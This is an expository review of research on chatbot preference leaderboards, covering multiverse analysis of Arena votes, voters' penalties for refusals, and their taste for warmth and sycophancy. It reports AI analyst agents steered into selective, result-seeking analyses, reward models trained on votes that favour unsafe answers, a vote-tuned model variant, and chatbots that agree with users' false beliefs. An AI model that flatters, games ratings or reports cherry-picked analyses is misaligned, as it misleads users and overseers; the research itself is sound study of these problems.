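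To test whether voters distinguish chatbot A from chatbot B at all, an analyst can shuffle the names A and B among battles against the same opponent, and toss a coin to decide whether to swap the names in each battle between the two. The prompts, answers and votes stay the same. This works if the platform chose between A and B at random while the votes were being collected.

But shuffling the names also gives A and B the same average style, so the test may find a difference even if A wins more votes only because it writes longer answers. To test for a difference in strength at equal style, the analyst needs another method, such as fitting an adjusted regression that forces A and B to have equal strength, using its probabilities to simulate new votes for every battle, and running all the specifications on the simulated votes. The result then depends partly on which regression generated the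 votes.

Running 648 specifications on 500 shuffled data sets requires 324,000 regressions. At ten seconds each, they would take about 37 days on one processor, or nine hours on a hundred. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest using a random sample of specifications when the full set is too large.

Analysts can also combine results by averaging e-values across specifications. An e-value measures the evidence for an effect. If there is no effect, it averages at most 1, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they all come from the same votes. If four specifications gave e-values of 40, 30, 5 and 1, the average would be 19, just short of 20.

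Rognon-Vael and Rossell (*The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*, 2026) tested several ways to compute e-values. The power to detect real effects was moderate unless the sample or the effect was large. It was slightly lower than that of a standard correction for multiple tests, except in large multiverses. They see combining evidence as the main advantage of e-values. E-values from independent data sets can be multiplied, so an e-value of 6 from Arena and one of 5 from Compar:IA would give 30, provided that both platforms had tested the same two models.

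A high average e-value doesn't mean a finding is robust. E-values of 80, 1, 1 and 1 average almost 21, although only one specification provides any evidence. The average tests whether there is an effect in at least one specification, and the shuffling test has a similar limit. Arena also has so many votes that even tiny gaps can be statistically significant. The size and direction of the gaps across the curve usually matter more than the joint p-value.

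### Why specifications aren't votes

One objection to multiverse analysis is that even if 70% of specifications favour model A, this is very weak evidence that A is better. All the specifications use the same data, so they tend to agree with one another whether they are right or wrong.

The résumé study shows how strong this tendency is. In all 90 specifications, résumés with Black names got fewer calls. But all 90 estimates also had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets, where names had no effect, so their agreement was weak evidence of an effect. The 85 significant results were strong evidence, because fewer than 1 in 500 shuffled data sets had at least that many.

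The percentage also depends on how many options the analyst lists. Only 27 of the 648 specifications in the design above have no style adjustment. Suppose A beats B in every adjusted specification and loses in every raw one. A would win in 96% of specifications but lose in all those that matter to a reader who wants the raw ranking. Adding another formula for length adjustment would raise the percentage without adding any evidence.

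Defenders of the method mostly accept this. Steegen et al. stress that a multiverse doesn't produce a single value or a pass mark, though they suggest averaging the p-values as a possible first summary, but only where all the options seem equally plausible. The joint test accounts for the overlap between specifications, because specifications run on the shuffled data overlap in the same way.

Another complaint is that choosing which options to list is itself subjective. Short et al. (2026) write in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that researchers' choices are often defensible but "rarely grounded in strong theoretical rationale". Simonsohn and colleagues reply that two experts who publish full curves can at least see whether they disagree about which analyses are valid, or whether they accept the same analyses and reported different ones.

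Publishing the list of specifications before looking at the results also helps. Steegen et al. point out that preregistering a single analysis wouldn't be enough, because an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary when made in advance. Linde and colleagues recommend preregistering a "mini-multiverse" of the most important choices. They used one with 144 combinations to recheck whether countries that trade more with China publish more news about it. Every estimate was positive, though some intervals included zero. That is more informative than a single significant result or thousands of minor variations.

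### When specifications answer different questions

The more serious objection, from Del Giudice and Gangestad's *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021), is that a multiverse treats its options as interchangeable when often they aren't. If an analyst includes five choices, each between two options of which one is clearly better, only 1 of the 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option every time. The other 97% can hide a real effect or make a false one look well supported.

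Analysis options can differ in what they estimate. Adding a control variable may change the question, and this applies to style adjustment of preference votes, where there is a long-running dispute over what should be estimated. Rognon-Vael and Rossell make the same criticism of specification curves that take a median over different sets of controls, arguing that such a median has no statistical meaning. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that a control variable often changes the interpretation of an effect, but their hurricane example also varies the controls.

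In the 648-specification design, an analyst chooses whether to hold each of length, formatting and tone equal, which gives eight questions. With three sets of prompts and three ways to weight voters, there are 72. For a given set of prompts and voter weighting, the raw ranking has three specifications, one per tie rule. The ranking at equal length and formatting has 18, from three length formulas, two ways to count formatting and three tie rules. Those 18 belong on one curve. Plotting all 648 together helps show how much the choices matter, but their median wouldn't be an answer to any of the 72 questions.

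Options can also differ in how well they measure something. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticise Orben and Przybylski's study of technology use and teenagers' well-being, which included more than 15,000 shortened versions of well-being questionnaires. About 80% of the variation in scores on one full questionnaire was signal, compared with about 14% for a single question. The rest was noise, which makes real associations look smaller.

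Tone is probably the least reliable style measure in an analysis of preference votes. If labelling mistakes make the rankings with and without the tone adjustment look similar, a reader could wrongly conclude that tone doesn't matter.

Options can also differ in precision. Keeping only hard prompts widens the intervals, so a gap that is significant on all prompts but not on hard ones may be the same size on both.

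Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting the choices before running any analysis. If the analyst has good reason to expect the options to be equivalent, all of them belong in the multiverse. If one option is clearly better, the analyst should use it and drop the others. If it is unclear whether the options are equivalent, the analyst can run them all but should call the result exploratory. The choice of length formula, for example, might no longer be uncertain if one formula consistently predicted new votes better than the others.

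### AI agents as analysts

Recruiting 29 teams takes months, but AI agents can now produce thousands of analyses cheaply. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents built on four language models a data set, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and let them choose everything else. The three data sets covered soccer referees, American voters and a trial of AI-assisted programming. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed an audit by another AI model, which checked for problems such as invented results. Even the analyses that passed often reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis.

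The agents' instructions had a large effect on how often they found support for the hypothesis. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, while others encouraged the agent to search for analyses that supported it. Between these extremes, the share of runs that found support differed by 34 percentage points for the voter data and 66 for the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference when the prompt didn't also encourage a search.

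The audit caught some of this, rejecting 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement to search, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. But the instructions still shifted the conclusions among the runs that passed. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, so it may have been more lenient with some runs than with others.

Leaderboards are an easy target for this kind of search, because companies have a lot to gain from a high rank and some of the votes are public. Even with just the eight specifications above, an agent promoting Claude 3.5 Sonnet could report the fully adjusted ranking on hard prompts, where Claude shares first place. An agent promoting Grok-2 could report the raw ranking on all prompts, where Grok-2 comes second and Claude comes sixth. Both rankings are defensible, so an auditor checking either one would find nothing wrong.

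Bertran and colleagues therefore want anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis to report a multiverse alongside it and disclose the prompts. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing alternatives helps readers by showing 48 people AI-generated data analyses. People who saw only one analysis, with an extreme result, relied on it too heavily and rarely thought of other ways to analyse the data. Those who saw several relied less on the extreme analysis and ended up closer to the median result. Most of the benefits shrank when people saw nine analyses instead of three, so a full curve of 648 analyses may need a few well-chosen examples beside it.

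### The nearest attempts on real votes

Nobody appears to have published a multiverse analysis of arena votes that crosses style adjustment with prompts, voter weights and tie rules, though several studies cover part of this. LMSYS crossed style with prompts in the eight specifications above. Ameli and colleagues varied the treatment of ties and related settings, but not style.

The 389 rankings by Moondra and colleagues all use the Bradley-Terry model and leave out "both are bad" votes, so they show how results differ between groups of votes but not between methods. Khalaf and colleagues searched about 136,000 Arena votes for pairs of models whose order reverses between prompt languages.

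The French study by Zilinskas and colleagues varies the most choices, including the style features and the kind of prompt. It doesn't run every combination, but an analyst who wanted to run a full multiverse could start with its published code, which rebuilds the table of battles from the Compar:IA data and runs each analysis from a separate script.

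## Do voters punish refusals?

Companies train chatbots to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. If voters prefer almost any answer to a refusal, preference rankings will favour less cautious models, and companies that want a high rank will have a reason to make their models refuse less. For this to happen, refusals must lose enough votes to change the order of the models. There is strong evidence that refusals lose votes on Arena, but the claim that they lose enough to change the order rests mostly on inference.

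### How refusals do on Arena

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 Arena battles that ended after one exchange. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a small language model, which sorted the rest by type. An ethical refusal declines for reasons of safety, law or morality. A technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price. A disclaimer raises one of these concerns but attempts the task anyway. The model chose the right category for 88% of the labelled answers held back for testing.

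The last two columns of the table follow from the other figures.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Win | Loss | Tie | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% | 52% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% | 46% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% | 36% |
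| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% | 29% |

Comparisons involving a refusal end in ties unusually often, probably because both models often refuse the same prompt. How the analyst counts ties therefore matters much more here than it does for whole rankings. An ethical refusal performs about 320 Elo points below an even match if ties are dropped, and about 160 below if each tie counts as half a win.

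Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers, and technical refusals won 13%. Pasch also fitted a regression that controls for which models were competing, the length of both answers, how closely each answer matched the prompt, and whether the opponent refused. In that regression, an ethical refusal was 37.5 percentage points less likely to win than a normal answer, and a technical refusal was 21.4 points less likely, which may mean that people resent unwillingness to answer more than inability.

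On Arena, the person who makes the request also casts the vote. Someone who asks for a phishing email has little reason to vote for a model that refused over one that wrote it, and the people who would receive the email don't get a vote.

### Which refusals lose less?

Pasch used OpenAI's moderation tool to check which prompts were clearly sensitive. It flagged only 30% of the prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal. The rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. On the 443 prompts flagged for illegal activity, refusals won 15% of the time and lost 34%, so voters still preferred the other answer more than twice as often.

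The wording of a refusal also seems to matter. Among ethical refusals, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a 9-point higher chance of winning, perhaps because longer refusals include an explanation or an alternative. A closer match to the prompt's content was associated with a 1.6-point gain.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested wording with a controlled experiment. They showed 480 people in the United States answers to questions that look harmless, such as a request for classic jokes. Each question came with a motive for the participant to adopt. The joke collector might be a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or someone looking for material to offend a particular group. GPT-4o had written five answers to each question:

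- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that offers a related topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and never says that it is refusing
- full compliance

Participants rated full compliance best regardless of their motive. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did, and the other two types of refusal fell in between. The experiment varied the type of answer to the same questions, so it is better evidence about the effect of wording than Pasch's correlations.

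The study provides less evidence about dangerous requests, because the team phrased every question neutrally and screened the answers to exclude harmful content. Nobody had to choose between a refusal and a harmful answer. Participants were also playing a role and rating one answer at a time. Partial compliance may score well partly because people don't notice that the answer leaves something out, and a company might not want to encourage unnoticed omissions.

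### Finding the penalty without looking for it

Pasch set out to study refusals. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, built a method that finds out what voters care about without being told what to look for. It works in three steps:

1. Convert both answers in each battle into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe each difference using about four out of 32 features.
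2. Have a language model describe each feature in words, and keep the descriptions that correctly predict where the feature appears in other battles.
3. Estimate how each feature affects the chance of winning, holding the difference in word count fixed.

On Arena, the feature "refuses user's request" had the largest effect. An answer that refused more than its rival was 31 percentage points less likely to win than one that refused less. Avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. That effect stayed the same after every battle containing an explicit refusal was removed, so some voters apparently preferred the sexual content itself.

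Movva and colleagues read battles in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that the losing model had often correctly refused a toxic request, while the winner had produced unsafe content. They then trained a reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Its accuracy was 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed the votes in the 1,000 battles with the strongest refusal feature, accuracy rose to 46.2%, and other abilities didn't measurably suffer. The gain is 37 percentage points, or about a fivefold increase, though the paper's summary gives it as 37%.

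The experiment shows that a fairly small set of votes can train a reward model to prefer unsafe answers. It doesn't measure the safety of any chatbot on the leaderboard. Arena's AutoEvals also rely on reward models trained on votes, so they could have the same preference unless Arena corrects for it.

Refusals are easier to identify than harm. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how models handle risky requests, compared the verdicts of two AI judges. Their measurements of needless refusals correlated at 0.990, but their measurements of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. The finding that Arena's voters reject refusals is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how often they choose a harmful response instead.

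### Adjusting for length

Brevity can't fully explain why refusals lose. Refusals are short and voters like long answers, but Pasch still found a large penalty with length held fixed, and so did Movva and colleagues.

Even so, a length-adjusted ranking may hide part of the penalty for refusing. Suppose a 30-token refusal is compared with a 400-token answer. LMSYS's length measure is then (30 − 400) / 430 = −0.86. If one standard deviation of that measure is 0.3 (an assumed figure), the 2024 length coefficient of 0.249 implies a 124-point disadvantage from length alone. The adjusted ranking would remove that disadvantage, which is nearly 40% of the 320-point penalty with ties dropped.

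How much of the refusal penalty analysts attribute to length depends on how they measure length. Pasch counted characters and found that an answer one standard deviation shorter was only 7.9 points less likely to win. An analyst who used that measure in a regression would attribute much less of the penalty to length.

### Treating refusal as a style

An analyst could also adjust for words associated with refusal, as Li and colleagues suggested in 2024. The adjusted ranking would then compare models at equal use of such words, so a model would lose nothing for refusing, whether it declined to help with a crime or to tell a harmless joke. Most of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data were responses to unflagged prompts, so much of what the adjustment removed would be fair complaints about the model.

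Refusal words also don't reliably identify refusals. To find answers to label, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", then sampled battles where at least one answer contained such a phrase. Of the 3,500 answers in those battles, 17% were ethical refusals, 18% were technical refusals, 25% were disclaimers and 41% were normal. A word count would treat disclaimers, which voters hardly mind, much like refusals, which they strongly dislike, and it would miss partial compliance.

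### Removing unsafe prompts

An analyst might instead drop the prompts that a moderation tool flags. In Pasch's data, this would remove 30% of the ethical refusals, including most of the clearly justified ones. Excluding ties, the remaining refusals win 11% of the time, compared with 20% for the removed ones. The penalty per refusal would therefore look slightly larger, but it would mostly measure how people react to needless caution. The filtered votes would provide almost no evidence about whether people punish a model for refusing a harmful request.

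### Do other voters feel the same?

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) compared three sets of human preferences: 10,000 English-language Arena battles from the summer of 2024; PRISM, whose participants mostly discussed values and controversial topics; and MultiPref, in which both experts and non-experts judged each pair of answers. An AI model marked which answer in each pair refused more, which contained less harmful information, and so on for 40 traits.

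The table shows how often the answer with more of a trait won, excluding ties. The team reports agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, which converts to these percentages. The figures in brackets are the share of pairs in which the answers differed on the trait.

| Trait | Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 13% (7%) | 34% (16%) | 59% (5%) |
| Contains less harmful information | 34% (6%) | 69% (12%) | 67% (6%) |
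| Includes more ethical considerations | 49% (19%) | 64% (48%) | 66% (27%) |
| Is more offensive | 87% (1%) | 29% (2%) | 15% (1%) |

Arena's voters usually chose the more harmful answer, while the other two groups usually chose the less harmful one. On MultiPref, refusals won slightly more often than they lost. The contrast is largest for offensive answers, but that row has the least data, with 70 relevant pairs on Arena.

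The choice of summary measure can hide this disagreement. Findeis and colleagues' main measure, strength, multiplies agreement by the share of pairs in which the trait differs. For refusals, strength is −0.05 on both Arena and PRISM, because voters penalize each refusal far more on Arena but refusals are more than twice as common in the PRISM data.

Movva and colleagues found the same kind of split. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training a helpful and harmless assistant, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win.

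These datasets differ in their prompts, models and instructions as well as their voters. In PRISM, for example, declining often means that the model won't give an opinion on abortion or religion, which is quite different from withholding instructions for a crime. A cleaner test would have several groups judge the same battles. Expertise alone may not lead voters to prefer safer answers, since the clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) often chose answers they had rated no safer than the alternative.

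The size of the penalty also varies within Arena, although all three analyses found one. In the Feedback Forensics data, refusing answers won 13% of decisive votes and their rivals 87%, a difference of about 75 points. The comparable figure from Movva and colleagues is 31 points. Their refusal feature appeared in 16% of battles, but an AI judge found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so the feature probably also picks up evasive answers that voters mind less. They also used different votes and held length fixed, which Findeis and colleagues did not.

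### Do cautious models rank lower?

The effect on a model's score depends on how often it refuses when its rivals don't. Pasch's regression allows a rough calculation. Suppose two equally strong models each win 34.5% of their battles against each other and tie the rest. If one of them starts to refuse one extra prompt in 100 on ethical grounds, its win rate falls by 0.375 percentage points and its loss rate rises by 0.32. That lowers its score by about 3.5 Elo points if the leaderboard drops ties, or 2.4 if ties count as half a win.

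With ties dropped, two extra refusals per 100 prompts would lower a model's score by 7 points, more than the gap between 33rd and 51st place on Arena's November 2026 board. Five extra refusals would lower it by about 17 points, the gap between first and third.

Leading models may no longer differ by that much. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Arena prompts to ten newer models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared each answer with GPT-4o's. The model that refused most often refused only about 3 more prompts in 100 than the one that refused least, a gap that would change scores by roughly 10 points. But the team had removed offensive prompts by hand, so the models could differ more on requests where caution matters. The 10-point estimate also assumes that a penalty estimated from older votes applies to newer models.

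Movva and colleagues tested the effect on rankings more directly by recalculating Arena scores after reversing the same 1,000 votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. These shifts overstate the effect of the refusal penalty, because reversing a vote turns a loss into a win, which moves a score about twice as far as deleting the vote would. The researchers also excluded questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding. If the recalculated scores excluded them too, refusals would affect those scores more than they affect the full leaderboard.

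Strict refusal policies haven't kept models from the top. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena data to jointly model whether a person enters a risky prompt and which answer they choose, given that a model may refuse. They modelled both because people who expect refusals may stop asking risky questions, which changes the mix of prompts behind a ranking. They found that proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but gave better answers and kept a larger share of the market. The stricter policies let weaker open-source models compete on risky prompts, so the proprietary models' lead could grow if every model had to follow the same policy. On this account, strict models lose some votes by refusing but more than make up for them with better answers.

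An analyst could measure how much refusing hurts each model by running Pasch's published classifier on Arena's released votes, then fitting the ranking with and without the battles in which exactly one model refused. Doing this separately for flagged and unflagged prompts would show how much of the change comes from refusing harmful requests and how much from refusing harmless ones.

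## Do voters reward warmth and agreement?

People who vote against refusals may also vote against corrections or in favour of praise. Discussions often mix up three chatbot habits: cheerful tone, flattery and sycophancy. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a twelve-line poem and calls it a sonnet. A cheerful chatbot answers brightly, whether it praises or criticises the poem. A flattering one calls the poem moving when it isn't. A sycophantic one, in the narrow sense used here, agrees that it is a sonnet. (Many researchers count flattery as sycophancy too.) These habits can occur separately, since a chatbot can cheerfully explain that a sonnet has fourteen lines or confirm the mistake in one dry sentence.

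Arena's voters seem to reward cheerfulness only slightly after controlling for length. People tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side in personal matters. Whether they prefer agreement with false beliefs depends on who is judging and what the belief is about.

### Arena's tone analysis

In its April 2025 analysis, LMArena fitted the regression twice. Both versions included its five tone labels and emoji count, but only one also included length and formatting.

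| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | not included |
| Headers | 0.029 | not included |
| Lists | 0.020 | not included |
| Bold text | 0.014 | not included |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

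Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of 98 Elo points, but in the full regression the very positive and neutral coefficients differ by only 0.054, or 9 points. The real gap is larger if LMArena standardized the labels, as LMSYS did with length. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.4 for each label, it would be 24 points, still only a quarter of the 98-point gap.

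The win rates are higher because they include the effects of everything else that cheerful answers have in common, not just tone. Suppose that very positive answers come from models that are 40 points stronger on average, and that these answers are also one standard deviation longer, which adds 41 points. Tone then accounts for the remaining 17 of the 98 points.

Leaving out length and formatting raises the tone coefficients, presumably because cheerful answers are longer and the regression attributes part of that advantage to tone, as it did with lists in LMSYS's data:

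tone coefficient without length ≈ tone coefficient with length + length coefficient × extra length of cheerful answers

The gap between very positive and neutral tone grows from 0.054 to 0.088 when the regression leaves out the other features. LMArena notes that positive tone keeps a strong effect "even without formatting", but omitting those features makes a strong effect easier to find. The coefficients from the full regression are better estimates of what tone itself contributes.

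Voters don't always prefer the more positive answer. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena suggests that some users asked for rudeness, for example by typing "Roast me", and voted for the chatbot that complied. The emoji coefficient is close to zero, perhaps because the preferences of voters who like emoji and those who dislike them nearly cancel out.

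When LMArena adjusted for style, emoji and tone together, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena describes Grok-3 and Maverick as strong in style and emotional appeal. But length could explain much of the movement, since a difference of one standard deviation in length has a larger estimated effect on votes than the difference between a very positive and a neutral tone.

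### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmed Al-Dahle, said in a launch statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that this was slightly below the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that testers soon noticed that the experimental version wasn't the one Meta had released.

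Within days, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to add the released version to the leaderboard and said it was updating its policies. The released version then ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Most of these rivals had been available for some time.

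Findeis and colleagues gave the released version the same prompts and had an AI model compare its answers with those the experimental version gave in the Arena battles. Their scores imply that the experimental version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs, used more bold and italic text in at least 96%, and was more enthusiastic in at least 95%. It was also less formal and followed requested formats less strictly.

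The episode suggests that a company can climb many places in the rankings by tuning a model for votes. It can't show how much of the gain came from tone, because length and formatting changed at the same time. The two versions may also have differed in accuracy or in how readily they answered.

Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is to list only models that are generally available to the public. Companies can still test several variants before release. LMArena planned to state explicitly that every company may do this, according to *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, its reply to criticism of its methods. It argued that fresh votes quickly remove the bias from selecting a winner. Fresh votes correct the score of a variant that won by luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a variant that wins because it flatters people.

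### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

One experiment closely resembled an Arena battle. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 Americans to describe a personal situation and discuss it with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. All three ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone and formatting.

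When asked which of three chatbots they would most want to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the affirming one, against 33% expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%. If people choose among three chatbots by the same rule that the Bradley-Terry model uses for two, the affirming one would win about 69% of battles against the more popular of the other two and 73% against the less popular.

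People who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Flattery is therefore a plausible explanation for the preference, and a more likely one than cheerful tone. One weakness is that the neutral answers may have read less naturally, because a model produced them by removing affirming language from a first draft.

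Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about conflicts between people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict in which the consensus on Reddit was that the narrator was in the wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, participants rated affirming answers about 9% higher in quality than non-affirming ones (roughly half a point on a seven-point scale). They also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were less willing to repair the relationship afterwards.

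In the first of these experiments, the other answers told the narrator they were wrong, so the ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues helps separate the two because it included a neutral chatbot that didn't criticise people, and they still preferred affirmation.

Making chatbots more flattering than they already are may do little to raise their ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 participants discussed three policy questions with one version. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than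 the default.

The default version was already agreeable. Its answers matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three benchmarks with two possible answers per question. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed differences of a quarter of a point.

The objective version was also much more likely to stick to a correct answer under pressure. On a benchmark where a simulated user repeatedly argued for an incorrect answer, its final answer was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. But participants didn't rate those answers, so the study doesn't show that people prefer false ones. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone and agreement together. Participants may have rated the objective version lower because of how it disagreed, in which case a warmer manner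 could raise its ratings without making it less accurate.

### Do voters prefer agreement with false beliefs?

Much of the concern that votes reward sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic training dataset, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A regression on all 23 features correctly predicted which answer people had preferred in 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing.

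Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of winning, though not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

GPT-4 gave separate scores for agreement with beliefs the user stated and agreement with beliefs the user only implied. The estimated effects of these two features had the strongest correlation of any pair, −0.3, so a higher estimate for one could be partly offset by a lower estimate for the other. Sharma and colleagues warned that the separate estimates might be unreliable and reported only the combined effect.

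A larger problem is that matching the user's beliefs is a fault only when those beliefs are wrong. The team's second test therefore used 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because the team had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 drafts. The workers also weren't the people who held the beliefs, and they couldn't look anything up. When they chose the wrong answer, they may have done so because they believed it, not because it flattered them.

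*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement in real votes from Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers. An AI grader judged whether each claim a user made was valid, then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

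The table shows how often each kind of answer won, counting only pairs in which the two answers differed in that respect. The figures in brackets are the share of all pairs that differed.

| Answer | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 59% (48%) | 59% (60%) | 52% (30%) |
| Only one to agree wrongly | 55% (20%) | 58% (15%) | 50% (13%) |
| Only one to challenge wrongly | 26% (9%) | 41% (14%) | 39% (3%) |

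On Arena, answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting won slightly more often than they lost, while answers that strongly disputed a valid claim lost about three times out of four. Voters therefore seem to dislike being corrected when they are right much more than they like agreement when they are wrong. A model that became less sycophantic by disputing everything would probably lose votes, many of them deservedly, because it would also dispute valid claims.

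These win rates are not adjusted for length or for which models were competing. Weak models may make more unjustified challenges and lose for other reasons too, so the 26% probably overstates the penalty for the challenge itself.

### Which findings survive a change of raters or prompts?

The evidence is strongest that people prefer affirmation in personal conversations, because this preference appears whether they discuss their own problems or read about someone else's, and whether the alternative response is neutral or critical. The evidence that people reward agreement with false beliefs is weaker.

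Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure the overall preference for agreement as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. With three AI graders, this gap was between 9 and 10 percentage points on Arena and between 7 and 11 on HH-RLHF. But any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer in an individual pair was more agreeable, or whether the two were equal, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random errors of this kind tend to make a real preference look smaller.

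The gap depends more on the dataset than on the grader. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23 points on Arena but −2 in Community Alignment. When Community Alignment users made unsupported claims about themselves, it was −8, so annotators tended to prefer the answer that validated the user less. Among the dataset's American annotators, the gap for contested claims users made about themselves was −14, so differences between countries don't fully explain the contrast. Some of these categories may contain only a little over 100 pairs, for which the margin of error is about 14 points, so the broad contrast is more reliable than any single figure.

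One possible reason for the difference is that Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that raters may reward an answer that agrees with a mistaken belief because it feels more supportive or because they share the belief. It conjectures that models trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts become more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent people. Having other people judge the same Arena battles would help test this explanation.

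The user's attitude also seems to matter. For valid claims on Arena, the gap was 22 points when users seemed closed to disagreement and 13 when they seemed open to it. For invalid claims by users who seemed open to disagreement, the gap was −3.5 points. This is too close to zero to show that these users preferred correction, but there is no sign that they preferred agreement.

Preferences about tone also vary between groups. Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM's participants preferred more polite and less casual language than Arena's voters did, and that both experts and non-experts in MultiPref favoured more formal answers. The experimental Maverick might have lost votes with these raters because of its informal manner. Even on Arena, warmth was not among the five traits most associated with winning, which were structured formatting, verbosity, factual correctness, examples and confidence.

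### What a tone adjustment can hide

If a model wins votes through flattery and usually flatters in a cheerful tone, adjusting for tone will lower its score. The adjustment makes the ranking better for comparing content, but it hides how well flattery wins votes, so a safety researcher studying that effect also needs the raw ranking.

Adjusting for tone can also favour the more sycophantic of two models. Suppose a warm model is always very positive in tone and corrects users' mistakes, while a dry model is always neutral and agrees with them. Suppose also that the warm model's tone is worth 9 points, the lower of the two estimates above. On Arena, wrongly agreeing with the user when the other answer doesn't is worth about 37 points. If this happens in a fifth of their battles, the dry model gains about 7 points overall, which adjusting for tone would not remove.

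If the models are otherwise equal, the warm one leads by 2 points in the raw ranking. Adjusting for tone removes its 9-point advantage but not the 7-point advantage of the dry, sycophantic model, because a tone label doesn't record whether an answer is true. The sycophantic model then leads by 7 points.

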